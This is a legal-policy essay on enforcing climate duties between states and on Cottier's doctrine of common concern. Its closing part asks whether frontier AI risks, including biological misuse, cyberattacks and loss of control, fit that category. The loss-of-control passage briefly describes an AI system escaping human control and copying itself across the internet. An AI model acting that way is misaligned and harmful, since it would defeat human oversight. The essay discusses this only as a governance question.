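The assumption about jurisdiction is the weakest part of this argument. A state cannot sue another before the International Court of Justice unless both have consented, however important the duty. The Court said so in its 1995 judgment in Portugal's case against Australia over East Timor. It agreed that the duty to respect peoples' right to self-determination is owed to all, but held that whether a duty is owed to all is a separate question from whether a state has consented to jurisdiction.

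The Court rejected the argument that the Paris Agreement's own procedures had replaced the ordinary rules on responsibility, so a tribunal would apply those rules to a breach of the agreement. But the agreement does not guarantee access to a tribunal. Its Article 24 applies the dispute clause of the climate convention, Article 14, under which a party may declare that it accepts the Court's jurisdiction, arbitration or both. A declaration applies only between parties that have accepted the same procedure. Only a handful of the nearly 200 parties have made one, and none of them is a major emitter. The Netherlands has accepted both procedures, and Solomon Islands has accepted arbitration. If talks have not settled the dispute after a year, a party can insist on conciliation, but the conciliators can only make recommendations.

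States may also accept the Court's jurisdiction in general, for all legal disputes with other states that have done the same. About 75 have done so, including Germany and Japan but not China, Russia or the United States. They often attach exceptions, and India's list is long. A state can also narrow its consent later to avoid future claims. The year after the Marshall Islands lost its case, the United Kingdom changed its declaration of consent to exclude most disputes about nuclear disarmament.

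The Law of the Sea Convention offers a better chance, because states that join it, including China and India, accept binding settlement of most disputes about its provisions. A claimant could rely on the law of the sea tribunal's 2024 opinion to argue that an emitter has failed to control greenhouse gases that pollute the sea. If the two sides have not chosen the same court, the case goes to arbitration. A non-injured state's standing is less certain under the Convention, although the tribunal's seabed chamber endorsed the general idea of such standing in 2011. Compulsory jurisdiction also does not guarantee compliance. China refused to take part in the arbitration that the Philippines brought over the South China Sea, and it rejected the award in 2016.

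These routes give other states little chance of suing the United States. It has not joined the Law of the Sea Convention, and it withdrew its general acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction in the 1980s. Once it has left the climate convention, any state will still be entitled to protest and demand that it comply with customary international law, but none will have an obvious court in which to sue.

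The Paris Agreement's compliance committee cannot settle disputes, provide remedies or determine responsibility, as the Court notes in paragraph 416. Under the committee's rules, a party can refer only its own difficulties. The committee can open a case itself when a pledge or a required report is missing, but it may not examine whether a pledge is adequate. Our European claimant therefore could not ask it to review the emitter's small target. Under the Montreal Protocol, by contrast, a party can report another party.

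Papadaki reports that Judge Nolte worried the opinion could give "false hopes" because the Court had not been clear enough about how hard climate litigation is. Just over a year after the opinion, Papadaki still discusses interstate climate suits as a future possibility. The finding on standing removes one obstacle to such suits. It also helps governments outside court, because a state that receives a formal protest can no longer answer that the sender has no legal interest in the matter.

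### How states received the opinion

At the UN climate conference in Belém in November 2025, Saudi Arabia called any mention of the opinion in the final texts a "red, red line", according to The Indian Express' *US, Russia vote against climate resolution on greenhouse emissions at UN*. Vanuatu then took the opinion back to the General Assembly, where a single state cannot block a text, and presented a draft resolution in January 2026. The United States urged other governments to press Vanuatu to withdraw it.

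The Assembly adopted a weaker version on 20 May 2026 as resolution 80/263 (the number given in United Nations University's *Cases of Practice*). The United Nations voting record shows 141 states in favour, 8 against and 28 abstaining. Belarus, Iran, Israel, Liberia, Russia, Saudi Arabia, the United States and Yemen voted against, and the abstainers included India, Turkey, Qatar and Nigeria. No state had objected in 2023 when the Assembly asked the Court for the opinion, according to Northeastern University School of Law's *UN General Assembly Adopts Resolution Endorsing Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* (2026).

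In the text circulated by the United Nations, the Assembly welcomes the opinion as "an authoritative contribution to the clarification of existing international law" and calls on all states to comply with their obligations "as identified by the Court". Saudi Arabia tried to replace the last phrase with "taking into account the views of the Court as appropriate", which would have let each government decide how much of the opinion to accept. The amendment failed by 97 votes to 34, according to UN Transcripts' *General Assembly* (2026), an automatically generated record of the debate.

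The Assembly also repeats the Court's finding that climate duties are owed to all states or to all parties, but it leaves out the words "common concern". It does use the other description the Court quoted in paragraph 95, a challenge of "civilizational proportions". The omission may have been accidental, but it suggests that states could accept the conclusion on standing without the designation. The finding appears only in the preamble, in a list of what the Court held, so it is weaker evidence of states' own legal views than a separate endorsement would be.

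In the debate recorded by UN Transcripts, the United States rejected the foundations of the opinion, denying that states have a duty to prevent significant harm to the global climate and saying that the climate treaties are the only source of climate obligations. If that were right, a state outside the treaties would owe no climate duties for others to enforce. Some supporters were also cautious, including Italy, which co-sponsored the resolution but warned against expansive readings of the opinion.

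The negotiators had also dropped a proposed International Register of Damage, which TAG24's *UN General Assembly passes resolution reinforcing nations' climate change obligations* says would have compiled evidence of loss attributable to climate change. Such a register could have helped claimants prove causation, the hardest part of a claim for compensation.

The Assembly instead asked the Secretary-General for a report on ways to advance compliance, "without implying any determination of responsibility". Climate Rights International's *UN* (2026) objects that this mandate rules out any assessment of whether states comply. The report is due during the session that begins in September 2027, and the Assembly will discuss the opinion again in the following session. Kuwait's amendment to remove that later discussion from the agenda lost by 100 votes to 33.

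## Attempts to make common concern a rule of its own

So far the designation has had legal effects only through other rules, such as an ambiguous treaty article or the law on standing. Some scholars want it to create duties of its own, which a state could breach even if it complied with every other rule.

Thomas Cottier, a professor of economic law at the University of Bern, has developed this idea furthest. He first outlined it in *The Emerging Principle of Common Concern* (2012), and from 2015 he led a research project in which doctoral students tested it on problems such as marine plastic, migration and monetary stability. Ahmad and Bogdanova were two of those students, so their account of the doctrine is well informed but sympathetic to it.

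### Which problems would count

Cottier distinguishes common concerns, which are problems, from the principle of common concern, which is the set of rights and duties that would follow from them. A problem qualifies only if it is real, crosses borders, and needs two or more states to act together. A polluted lake on a border would pass that test, so Cottier also requires that the problem be likely to damage global peace, stability and welfare.

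Climate change clearly meets the threshold and the lake does not, but problems that start inside one country are harder to judge. Ahmad and Bogdanova argue that grave and systematic human rights abuses can qualify, because such abuses may drive very large numbers of people across borders. They count people who flee economic collapse under a government funded by oil or minerals, as well as those who flee violence.

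Cottier's threshold does not match how states have used the term. Sánchez Castillo (2020), in *International law and the sustainable governance of shared natural resources*, counts four subjects that treaties explicitly recognise as common concerns: climate change, biodiversity, plant genetic resources, and the safeguarding of intangible cultural heritage, such as traditional music and crafts. It is hard to see how losing such heritage would threaten world peace. Cottier, however, would include the stability of the financial system, which states have not designated as a common concern. His threshold is a proposal about how states should use the term, and a fairly sensible one, since a label that covers everything would be useless as a source of duties.

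He does not offer a closed list of common concerns, because new ones may arise from globalisation and technology. He expects states to recognise them through "claims and responses", in which one government claims that a problem is a common concern and others accept or reject the claim through what they say and do. If enough of them accept it, the recognition becomes customary law. States can also recognise a concern by treaty.

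Custom has often formed when some states make a claim and others copy it or don't object. In 1945 the United States claimed the resources of the continental shelf off its coast. Other coastal states made similar claims, few governments objected, and by 1969 the International Court of Justice treated the right as customary. But that claim offered every coastal state something valuable. On Cottier's theory, a claim that a problem is a common concern would require every state to do more, so states will probably be much less receptive to it.

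### The three duties

Under Cottier's proposal, once states had recognised a common concern, each would have to cooperate on it. Customary international law already requires states to cooperate on the environment, but Cottier's duty would cover any recognised concern and demand more. States would have to consult each other in good faith to set up suitable institutions, divide the tasks and carry them out on time. They would also have to align related fields so that, for example, trade rules did not obstruct climate policy.

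Cottier's second duty, which he calls "homework", would require each state to take adequate steps against the problem in its own territory, within its means and with regard to fairness. He writes that national efforts against global warming follow from the principle "independently of treaty obligations". This now adds little on climate, since the Court has found that customary law already requires states to make a diligent effort to prevent harm. The duty would add more where no one abroad is harmed. For example, it could apply if a government let a unique species die out in one valley, even though neighbouring states could show no damage and the biodiversity convention requires only what is possible and appropriate.

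The third duty is to make other states comply, if necessary by acting alone. Under the traditional rules, a state can regulate conduct abroad only if that conduct has a sufficient link to its own territory. Competition authorities can act against a foreign cartel, for instance, because it raises prices at home. Cottier would replace the territorial link with a test of whether the measure helps to deal with the common concern. A government could then act against highly polluting factories abroad even if the pollution did not affect its own territory.

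In 2012 he presented this mainly as a right, and said that the most difficult question was how far it was also an obligation. The summary of his 2021 chapter, *The Principle of Common Concern of Humankind*, is firmer, describing a principle that "obliges states to act and take countermeasures" against states that free-ride, subject to proportionality. According to Ahmad and Bogdanova, his reason is that governments with only a right to act will use it when it suits them politically and economically, and that many lack the power to use it at all.

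His main precedent in 2012 was the responsibility to protect, the idea that other states should step in when a government fails to protect its people from atrocities. He cited NATO's 2011 intervention in Libya as its first application. But the UN Security Council had authorised that intervention, so it is poor evidence for a duty to act alone.

### What is law and what is proposal

Cottier proposes the doctrine as future law, though his wording makes it easy to mistake for existing law. In the 2012 paper he writes that the principle "obliges governments to take action" at home, but he introduces it as something that international law "should recognize and develop". He also concedes that the scope of common concern is "still largely undefined". The 2021 summary refers to a "future principle" that "could emerge". Ahmad and Bogdanova use the doctrine to separate lawful from unlawful sanctions,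 and they describe this use as *de lege ferenda*, meaning based on the law as it ought to be.

| Duty | Existing law | What Cottier would add |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Required by custom for the environment, otherwise mainly by treaty | A duty for every recognised common concern, including institutions and timely results |
| Act at home | Treaty duties, and due diligence to prevent harm abroad | A duty that does not depend on a treaty or on harm to another state |
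| Secure others' compliance | Protests, legal claims and lawful trade measures; countermeasures by non-injured states are disputed | A right for every state to act, and eventually an obligation |

The duties also depend on each other. A state may take countermeasures only in response to a breach, and free-riding is not in itself a breach. If a state has no legal duty to act at home, other states cannot lawfully take countermeasures against it for failing to act.

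This makes consent a serious difficulty for the doctrine. According to Ahmad and Bogdanova, Cottier says the doctrine respects sovereignty because it doesn't compel any state to subscribe. He also argues that sovereignty exists to secure people's peace and welfare, so a government that deals with shared threats is doing its job as a sovereign. That is a reasonable account of what governments are for, but the states that most need pressure are the least likely to subscribe. To reach them, the doctrine would have to bind states that haven't subscribed, and its supporters would then have to show that it has become a customary rule.

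### A carbon charge at the border

Trade measures are the most practical way for one state to influence production in another. Suppose a country makes its steelmakers pay €80 for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. To keep production from moving abroad, it charges imported steel at the same rate and deducts any carbon price the foreign maker has already paid. The European Union's carbon border adjustment mechanism, which entered its definitive phase in January 2026, works roughly like this.

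A foreign plant emits 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide for each tonne of steel and pays €10 per tonne of carbon dioxide at home, where the importing country's price is €80. The border charge is 2 × (€80 − €10), or €140 per tonne of steel. With the €20 already paid at home, the carbon cost is €160 per tonne of steel, the same as a domestic plant with the same emissions would pay.

The rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO) forbid a member to treat imports worse than similar domestic goods. On these figures the charge probably complies with this rule, although the exporter could argue that steel is the same product however it is made. A second rule forbids a member to favour one trading partner over another. The charge on identical steel from a country with a carbon price of €60 would be only €40 instead of €140. Because the charge varies with the country of origin, it may well break this second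 rule.

The importing country could then rely on the exception for conserving "exhaustible natural resources", which the WTO's judges applied to sea turtles in 1998. The WTO had already accepted in 1996 that clean air is such a resource, as the commentary in the International Law Commission's *Protection of the atmosphere* (2021) notes. Finally, the country must not apply the charge in a way that discriminates arbitrarily or unjustifiably between countries, or use it as a disguised restriction on trade. The United States failed this test in the turtle case, changed its rules, and won in 2001 after Malaysia challenged them again.

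In the same example, the charge could become protectionist if the government gave its own steelmakers free permits for three quarters of their emissions. A domestic plant would then pay €40 per tonne of steel, while the foreign plant would still pay €160 in all. The charge would protect the domestic industry at least as much as the climate, and it would be very hard to defend.

None of this analysis requires the words "common concern", but they might help with a question left open in 1998. The judges noted then that the turtles passed through American waters, and did not decide whether a state may protect a resource that has no link to its territory. Carbon dioxide already has such a link, since emissions anywhere warm the importing country. The designation would be more useful to a government that wanted to tax timber from a distant rainforest.

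In the 2014 paper, Cottier and colleagues present common concern as both the foundation of unilateral action and its limit, within WTO rules. Cottier does not claim that it overrides trade law, but he adds that states would have to use the rights they have. WTO members would be "under an obligation" to use their tariffs and other trade policies against polluting methods of production. He also mentions milder means, such as labels and lower tariffs for clean products. Taken literally, this obligation would put a country in breach if it bought coal-made steel on the same terms as clean steel, and very few governments seem likely to accept that.

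Ahmad and Bogdanova add the condition that countries with border charges also support the transfer of low-carbon technology, so that the charges don't impose unreasonable costs on low- and middle-income countries. In the steel example, the importing country might use the revenue to help the foreign plant replace its furnaces.

### Countermeasures by states that are not injured

A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act that a state takes to make a wrongdoer stop, such as banning all of an emitter's goods in breach of a trade agreement or freezing its central bank's reserves. A charge that complies with WTO rules breaks no law, so it is not a countermeasure. An injured state may take countermeasures within limits, but whether a non-injured state may do so is unsettled.

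Article 54 of the International Law Commission's 2001 Articles on State Responsibility preserves the right of non-injured states to take "lawful measures" against the wrongdoer. The Commission chose that phrase instead of "countermeasures" and so left open which measures are lawful. Ahmad and Bogdanova accept that the matter "remains debatable".

State practice on third-party countermeasures is mixed. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the European Union, the United States, Japan and others, none of which Russia had attacked, froze the Russian central bank's reserves. Supporters of third-party countermeasures count this as a very large precedent. Sceptics reply that these governments seldom called their measures countermeasures, and that a majority in the General Assembly regularly votes to condemn unilateral economic coercion.

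Cottier's doctrine would settle the question by allowing such measures, but only as a last step. Ahmad and Bogdanova show how this would work for human rights. If a government can't protect its people because it lacks money or staff, it should ask for help, and other states should provide it. If it deliberately abuses them, it must give information and cooperate with states that want to investigate. Other states could impose sanctions only if it neither cooperated nor ended the abuses. This is more orderly than the present approach, but the steps come from the doctrine and aren't implied by the words "common concern".

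Even if custom allowed third-party countermeasures, a state could not easily plead them at the WTO. Ahmad and Bogdanova read the WTO agreements as a special regime that sets aside the general rules on responsibility. The agreements have a security exception, which allows trade restrictions in an "emergency in international relations". They think this exception leaves governments almost complete freedom and does not require sanctions to be proportionate. Since 2019, however, WTO panels have examined whether there was an emergency, and in 2022 one of them rejected this defence for American steel tariffs. At the WTO, a principle of common concern could be more useful for restraining sanctions than for authorising them.

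### Power, protectionism and the proposed safeguards

Only states with large markets can put much pressure on others. If an island state buys 0.01% of a large emitter's exports, the emitter would lose almost nothing from a boycott, and the island might lose its cheapest supplier. States with large markets may also be the ones refusing to share low-carbon technology. Ahmad and Bogdanova point out that the economies able to punish such a refusal are also the main sources of the technology.

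Cottier expects governments to resist such measures and perhaps to retaliate. He thinks the friction would be useful, because states that dislike unilateral charges would have a reason to negotiate common rules. This is somewhat plausible, since the trade bans in the Montreal Protocol did make it costly to stay outside the treaty. But a group of states had agreed on those bans in advance, with an exemption for non-parties that met the same standards. If a single large importer sets its own terms, other states have a reason to negotiate, but they do so from a weak position.

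He also admits that common concern will "trigger economic protectionism". He replies that trade lawyers routinely distinguish honest measures from disguised ones, so the difficulty is no reason to reject the principle. The steel example supports him, since the free permits are easy to find and their effect is easy to calculate. Governments still worry about protectionism, however. In comments published in 2020 on the International Law Commission's atmosphere guidelines, Argentina stressed the need to avoid trade restrictions disguised as environmental measures.

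To prevent abuse, the doctrine would allow a state to act only when necessary, after giving notice, in proportion and openly, and a court should be able to review what it did. Most of these safeguards resemble the rules that already apply to injured states, which must first demand compliance and offer to negotiate. Proportionality is usually measured against the injury a state has suffered, so it is harder to apply to a state that has suffered none. If thirty states each imposed a modest sanction, the total could still be crushing, and a duty on every state to respond would make that more likely.

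Judicial review is the weakest of the safeguards. In 2012 Cottier could reasonably say that WTO dispute settlement would handle doubtful measures. But the WTO's Appellate Body stopped functioning in December 2019, so a state that loses before a panel has often been able to block the ruling by filing an appeal that can't be heard. Outside trade law, a court needs the consent of both states to hear a dispute. The safeguards would probably restrain a government that wanted to act lawfully, but they give a small state no leverage over a large one.

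### The Commission's atmosphere guidelines

Cottier's method requires a claim and a response, and both are well documented for the atmosphere. In 2013 the International Law Commission began work on the protection of the atmosphere, with Shinya Murase as special rapporteur, the member who drafts the texts. The Commission accepted unusually tight restrictions, under which the guidelines were not to interfere with political negotiations, fill gaps in treaties or add new principles to them.

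In 2015 Murase proposed a guideline stating that the atmosphere is essential for life, "and hence the degradation of the atmosphere is a common concern of humankind". He reasoned largely by analogy with climate change and proposed nothing like Cottier's three duties. According to the 2015 records of the International Law Commission, one member was somewhat reassured because Murase's report clearly excluded the expansive interpretations of "certain academics". In earlier debates, this member had wanted the Commission to establish the principle's implications before recognising it, and he was still not convinced about the form recognition should take.

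According to the International Law Commission's *Summary records of the first part of the sixty-seventh session* (2015), another member saw the draft as a statement of general principle and thought that the next guideline, on protecting the atmosphere, was the one that asserted an obligation. Even supporters could therefore accept the phrase without agreeing that it created a duty.

The majority did not accept this. Sánchez Castillo records the objections that the concept was unclear, that state practice did not sufficiently support it, and that its link with obligations owed to all states needed explaining. Some members also doubted that pollution drifting from one country into its neighbour concerned all of humankind. The Commission deleted the guideline. In the preamble it called the protection of the atmosphere "a pressing concern of the international community as a whole", and explained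 that it meant this as a statement of fact, without normative force.

Sánchez Castillo argued that the Commission was wrong to drop the phrase "common concern". She reasoned that black carbon, methane and some other pollutants both pollute the air and warm the planet, so if climate change is a common concern, the degradation of the atmosphere must be one too. Her argument works well for those pollutants but less well for ones that mainly damage lungs or lakes. She also argued that because the phrase was unclear, the Commission should restore it and explain it.

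The Commission's members are independent experts, and governments respond to their work separately. Ahmad and Bogdanova list the governments that took a position in 2015 and those that later asked for the phrase to be restored. The reasons in the last column come from the governments' own comments.

| Government | 2015 | Comments published in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Preferred "common concern" | Its return may be justified, since no state can protect the atmosphere alone |
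| Portugal | Preferred "common concern" | A normative statement is better than a factual one |
| Micronesia | Preferred "common concern" | Did not ask for its return |
| Nordic countries | Listed as supporting "pressing concern" | "Common concern" is the established term, and the Commission could clarify it |
| Japan | Supported "pressing concern" | The Commission should reconsider in view of the Paris Agreement |
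| Netherlands | Not listed | The fear of legal consequences is unconvincing, and new terms cause confusion |
| Antigua and Barbuda | Not listed | The climate treaties already use the phrase |
| China, France, Israel, Singapore, South Korea, Spain and Sri Lanka | Supported "pressing concern" | Did not ask for its return |

Ahmad and Bogdanova conclude that states' views had changed "overwhelmingly" after the Paris Agreement. That is a broad claim to base on ten states, counting the five Nordic countries separately. Germany and Portugal had always favoured the phrase. In comments published in 2020, the Nordic countries wrote that they had already expressed regret in earlier comments that the phrase was missing, so their views either changed soon after 2015 or changed less than the list suggests. Japan changed its position most clearly, but it asked only for a fresh discussion. The United States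 opposed adopting the guidelines at all, partly because it thought non-binding guidelines should not assert that "States have the obligation" to act.

The phrase returned in the preamble that the International Law Commission adopted in 2021, which calls atmospheric pollution and atmospheric degradation "a common concern of humankind". The Commission also explained the phrase, as the Nordic countries and Sánchez Castillo had wanted, though probably not in the way they had hoped. According to the commentary, the phrase identifies a problem that requires cooperation from the entire international community. But its inclusion "does not create, as such, rights and obligations", and in these guidelines it does not entail duties owed to all states.

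The duties are in the numbered guidelines, which require states to protect the atmosphere with due diligence (guideline 3) and to cooperate "as appropriate" (guideline 8). The Commission presented these as obligations without deriving them from common concern. Four years later, the International Court of Justice found that customary climate duties are owed to all states, and it did not rely on the phrase either.

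In 2015 the Commission removed the phrase because its legal consequences were unclear, and in 2021 it restored it, while stating that the phrase had no legal consequences of its own. Ahmad and Bogdanova treat its return as strong evidence of broad acceptance and write that it "cements its status as an emerging principle". The return does show that the phrase had become acceptable again, but not that it had gained legal effect. The draft resolution on the guidelines, as summarised by the United Nations, welcomed the completed work and took note of governments' comments, which does not amount to endorsing everything in the text.

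### The high seas agreement

The International Union for Conservation of Nature, whose members include governments and conservation groups, proposed including common concern as a general principle in a binding article of the 2023 agreement on biodiversity beyond national jurisdiction. It pointed out that states had already recognised the conservation of biodiversity as a common concern in 1992. Negotiators left common concern out, and Article 7 lists the common heritage of humankind instead.

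Ahmad and Bogdanova explain this by the agreement's close ties to the Law of the Sea Convention, which already made the deep seabed common heritage. Money probably mattered too, because developing countries wanted a share of the benefits from genetic material found in the high seas. Common heritage has a history of benefit-sharing, while common concern does not entitle anyone to revenue.

The negotiators therefore did not deliberately reject common concern, and some scholars regard the outcome as a missed opportunity. But the two terms are compatible, so the negotiators could have listed both. A few months earlier, in December 2022, the parties to the biodiversity convention had written in the Kunming-Montreal framework that reversing the loss of biodiversity "is a common concern of humankind". Many of the same governments used the phrase in a non-binding text but did not include it among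 the principles of a treaty.

### Whether this practice supports a customary rule

States often use the phrase "common concern". But a customary rule containing Cottier's duties would have to rest on governments cutting pollution, sharing technology or imposing sanctions, and saying that they do so because the designation obliges them to. Ahmad and Bogdanova themselves describe the link between the designation and specific duties as being at an "early stage of emergence in state practice".

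On the present evidence, common concern is not a rule of its own. States and the Commission have accepted the label for a growing number of problems, but have been careful to say or imply that it creates no duties. Under Cottier's own test of claims and responses, they have accepted the label but rejected the duties he attaches to it.

His supporters Ahmad and Bogdanova reply that contestation is a normal part of a norm's development, and cite the political scientist Wayne Sandholtz for the point that rejecting a norm does not necessarily end it. This is true of many norms that later became law. But if states' acceptance and states' resistance both count as progress, no one can use the argument to tell whether the rule exists yet.

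The most favourable piece of state practice is probably Switzerland's written statement in the climate proceedings before the International Court of Justice. Ahmad and Bogdanova report that Switzerland used common concern to argue for a wider reading of the duty to prevent harm and to urge all states to act together. The obligation still came from an existing customary rule, and common concern was used to interpret it.

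## Whether frontier AI fits the category

Cottier expects new common concerns to arise from technology, and frontier AI is an obvious candidate. But a search of the web, the news and recent preprints found no treaty, UN resolution, summit declaration or scholarly work that calls AI a common concern of humankind. The search did not cover treaty databases or the UN's document system, and it could easily have missed a national statement or a passage in a long article. It is less likely to have missed a public campaign like Malta's in 1988.

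### What states and experts have called it

The closest wording comes from China. *Avoiding Catastrophic Risks for Healthy Development of AI* (2023), an article from a Chinese research centre, groups AI with pandemics and nuclear war as dangers "concerned with the interests of all humankind". In October 2023, the Chinese government described AI governance as "a common task" for every country. This is nearly the same idea, since a common concern can be a task as well as a problem. But "common task" has no legal history, unlike "common concern", which several treaties and courts have used.

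| Text | Wording on AI | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | Many risks are "inherently international in nature" | Political declaration by 28 states and the European Union |
| General Assembly resolution 78/265 (2024) | "Safe, secure and trustworthy" systems should support development | Soft law; civilian uses only |
| Global Digital Compact (2024) | Governance "for the benefit of humanity" | Soft law |
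| Venice statement (2024) | AI safety is "a global public good" | Scientists' statement, with no legal force |
| Council of Europe's AI convention (2024) | Some uses may undermine human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Treaty; can bind only the states that join |
| US-China announcements (September 2026) | "Risks and benefits" | Political commitment to exchange views |

The Council of Europe's convention is the only treaty among these texts, and the others are not legally binding. The convention mainly protects people from harmful uses of AI by governments and companies, and a party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security.

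The official texts are often more about benefits than dangers. Many of the compact's aims concern access to digital technology beyond rich countries, as The Irish Times' *A global pact to keep AI in check* (2024) notes. Governments were more specific about danger at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They agreed to help identify the point at which frontier AI's risks "would be severe without appropriate mitigations", according to *AI risk thresholds policy recommendations for the AI Action Summit* by the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank.

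Agreement on general language has since become harder. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted an American resolution on AI and then a Chinese one, both without a vote. On 25 November 2026 its Second Committee, which handles economic questions, approved a Russian draft by 79 votes to 57. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports 47 abstentions, while CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026) reports 42. The full Assembly will take up the draft in December.

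According to CNews, the draft calls for wider access to AI for developing countries and warns against a monopoly by a few companies and states. Its wording on human rights is very close to the American resolution of 2024. The United States complained that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches, while Canada, Australia and New Zealand called their objections mainly procedural. Although the committee was not voting on whether AI's risks concern everyone, designating AI a common concern needs something like the consensus of 1988, and states could not reach that even on a non-binding text that leaves out military uses.

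The UN has meanwhile set up institutions for AI without declaring it a common concern. UN News (2026) describes the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly backs, as the first global scientific panel on the technology. Governments held the first session of a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026. In 1988, by contrast, the Assembly endorsed the new climate panel and declared climate change a common concern in the same resolution.

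The United States and China disagree about how far the rest of the world should be involved in governing AI. CNews reports that at the Security Council in September 2026, the American representative rejected global governance of AI, while the Chinese side called for restrictions and close cooperation. The same month, the two governments announced a bilateral dialogue. Both announcements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), provide for an exchange of views and a channel for incidents, though the American one uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, and the Chinese one uses "AI".

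On 19 November Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement recorded this. In 2024 Joe Biden and Xi had affirmed human control over the use of nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, which predates the Shenzhen meeting, calls the 2024 affirmation the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. Both understandings limit how each government uses AI but not what its companies may build.

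"Global public good", the phrase in the Venice statement, is an economic term. A public good, such as a published method for testing whether a model is dangerous, is something people can use without paying for it and without leaving less for others. Public goods are usually undersupplied because each state can wait for another to pay. The term therefore supports a claim for funding, but it has no role in the law that determines which states may object to a breach. Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* reproduces the scientists' recommendations, which include an international body, registration of advanced models, and research funds that would grow to a third of AI research and development. Governments could adopt all of these without calling AI safety a global public good.

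### Four problems and one threshold

Cottier's threshold applies to problems, and frontier AI is a technology that causes several. To meet it, a problem has to be real, cross borders, require states to act together, and be likely to damage global peace, stability and welfare.

Misuse for biological weapons probably fits the category best. A capable model could help a small group to design or produce a pathogen, and a contagious disease would soon spread to other countries. No state can prevent this alone, because the group can use a model from whichever country has the weakest safeguards. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion article that the Geneva Centre for Security Policy republished, says almost no government disputes the danger. It cites the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who said in May 2026 that Washington and Beijing would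 set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models from terrorists. A paper from Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing, argues that neither the US nor China benefits if small groups gain abilities that once required a state laboratory.

It is less clear how much help the models give. More than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wrote the International AI Safety Report. Its second edition, published in February 2026, says several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices. This is a good reason for caution, though it doesn't show how great the danger is. But since one success could start a pandemic, even modest help would probably meet the threshold.

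Cyberattacks by AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, are better documented. According to the GCSP article, government intelligence teams have recorded hostile states using frontier models to automate attacks. EconoTimes reports that a Microsoft executive told the Security Council in November 2026 that the median time between discovering a security weakness and having a working attack was under 24 hours. An agent can attack a hospital in one country from rented servers in another, on the orders of someone in a third, so investigators need help from all three governments.

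Most cyberattacks are nonetheless far below the threshold. Stealing a shop's customer records is a crime, but like the pollution of a single lake, it doesn't threaten world peace. An attack on a power grid or on the systems that control nuclear weapons might, and the Tsinghua CISS paper warns that a rival could mistake such an incident for deliberate escalation. A designation would therefore have to be limited to severe attacks. Governments also carry out cyberattacks on purpose, whereas they emit carbon dioxide only as a by-product of other activities. A government that wants to keep the ability to carry out cyberattacks may be reluctant to accept that they are a common concern.

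Loss of control means that a system acts in ways nobody intended and nobody can easily stop it. Large-scale loss of control would clearly pass the threshold, since a system that could copy itself over the internet might soon be running in many countries. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, quote the first edition of the International AI Safety Report on the worst outcome, the "marginalisation or extinction of humanity".

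The dispute is over whether the problem is real. The 2026 edition judged that the systems of the time lacked the abilities needed for a loss of control but were improving in relevant ones, and it recorded wide disagreement about how likely that outcome was. Much more capable models have been released since then, and some of the people who build them are worried. In an essay of 22 November 2026 quoted by VOA, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that it was "hard to imagine" that humanity could keep control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people. The GCSP article still calls loss of control the most debated of the risks on which the major powers are starting to agree.

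This uncertainty does not rule out a designation. States declared climate change a common concern in 1988, before the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had published its first assessment, because the risk was plausible and very serious. The case for AI is slightly weaker, however, because physicists had understood the greenhouse effect for decades, while no comparable theory predicts when an AI system would escape control.

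Job losses are the weakest candidate for a common concern. *Artificial Intelligence*, by The Elders, a group of former political leaders and other public figures, lists mass unemployment among AI's risks and calls the question of whom AI benefits and harms "a shared global challenge". As of February 2026, the International AI Safety Report had found no clear effect on total employment, but some signs of lower demand for young workers in the most exposed occupations.

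Job losses from AI can cross borders and affect many countries, but those countries may not have to solve the problem together. If a London bank replaces its call centre in Manila with American software, income moves from Filipino workers to an American company. The Philippines can retrain the workers or pay them benefits without anyone's permission, if it has the money. It needs other states mainly to tax the American company. The GCSP article leaves job losses off its list of shared risks but includes mass persuasion. Job losses could still fit the category if unemployment rose quickly in many countries at once, because that might threaten stability the way a financial crisis does, and Cottier counts financial stability as a common concern.

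### The case for the climate analogy

In September 2026 Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, sent states and AI companies an open letter that fits the analogy well. According to insider.gr's *ΟΗΕ*, he wrote that no country can regulate this technology alone and urged the few countries with leading developers to align their rules so that competition would not weaken them. *Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* (2023) compares ungoverned AI to a "tragedy of the commons", in which people ruin a shared resource because each gains by using more of it.

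Suppose two countries can each restrain their AI developers or let them race. If both restrain them, neither country gains or loses. If only one races, it gains 7 from taking the lead and the other loses 7 from falling behind. Each also loses 4 from the added danger, so the racing country ends up with 3 and the other with −11. If both race, neither gets a lead and each loses 6 from the greater danger. Racing is the better choice whatever the other country does, since 3 is better than 0 and −6 is better than −11. Both countries therefore race, and both end up worse off than if they had restrained their developers.

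Countries face a similar trap with emissions, but a country that cuts its emissions alone mostly loses money. One that slows its AI developers alone may fall behind a military rival, so it has even less reason to go first.

Harm from frontier AI also adds up differently from harm from climate change. Warming depends on total emissions, so if countries with 2% of emissions refuse to cut them, the others can still achieve nearly all of the reduction. Protection against biological misuse depends much more on the weakest safeguard. If nineteen of twenty equally capable models have safeguards that block help with a pathogen, a terrorist can use the twentieth. States therefore need each other's cooperation more than they do on climate, but they gain less if a few refuse to cooperate.

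### The case against it

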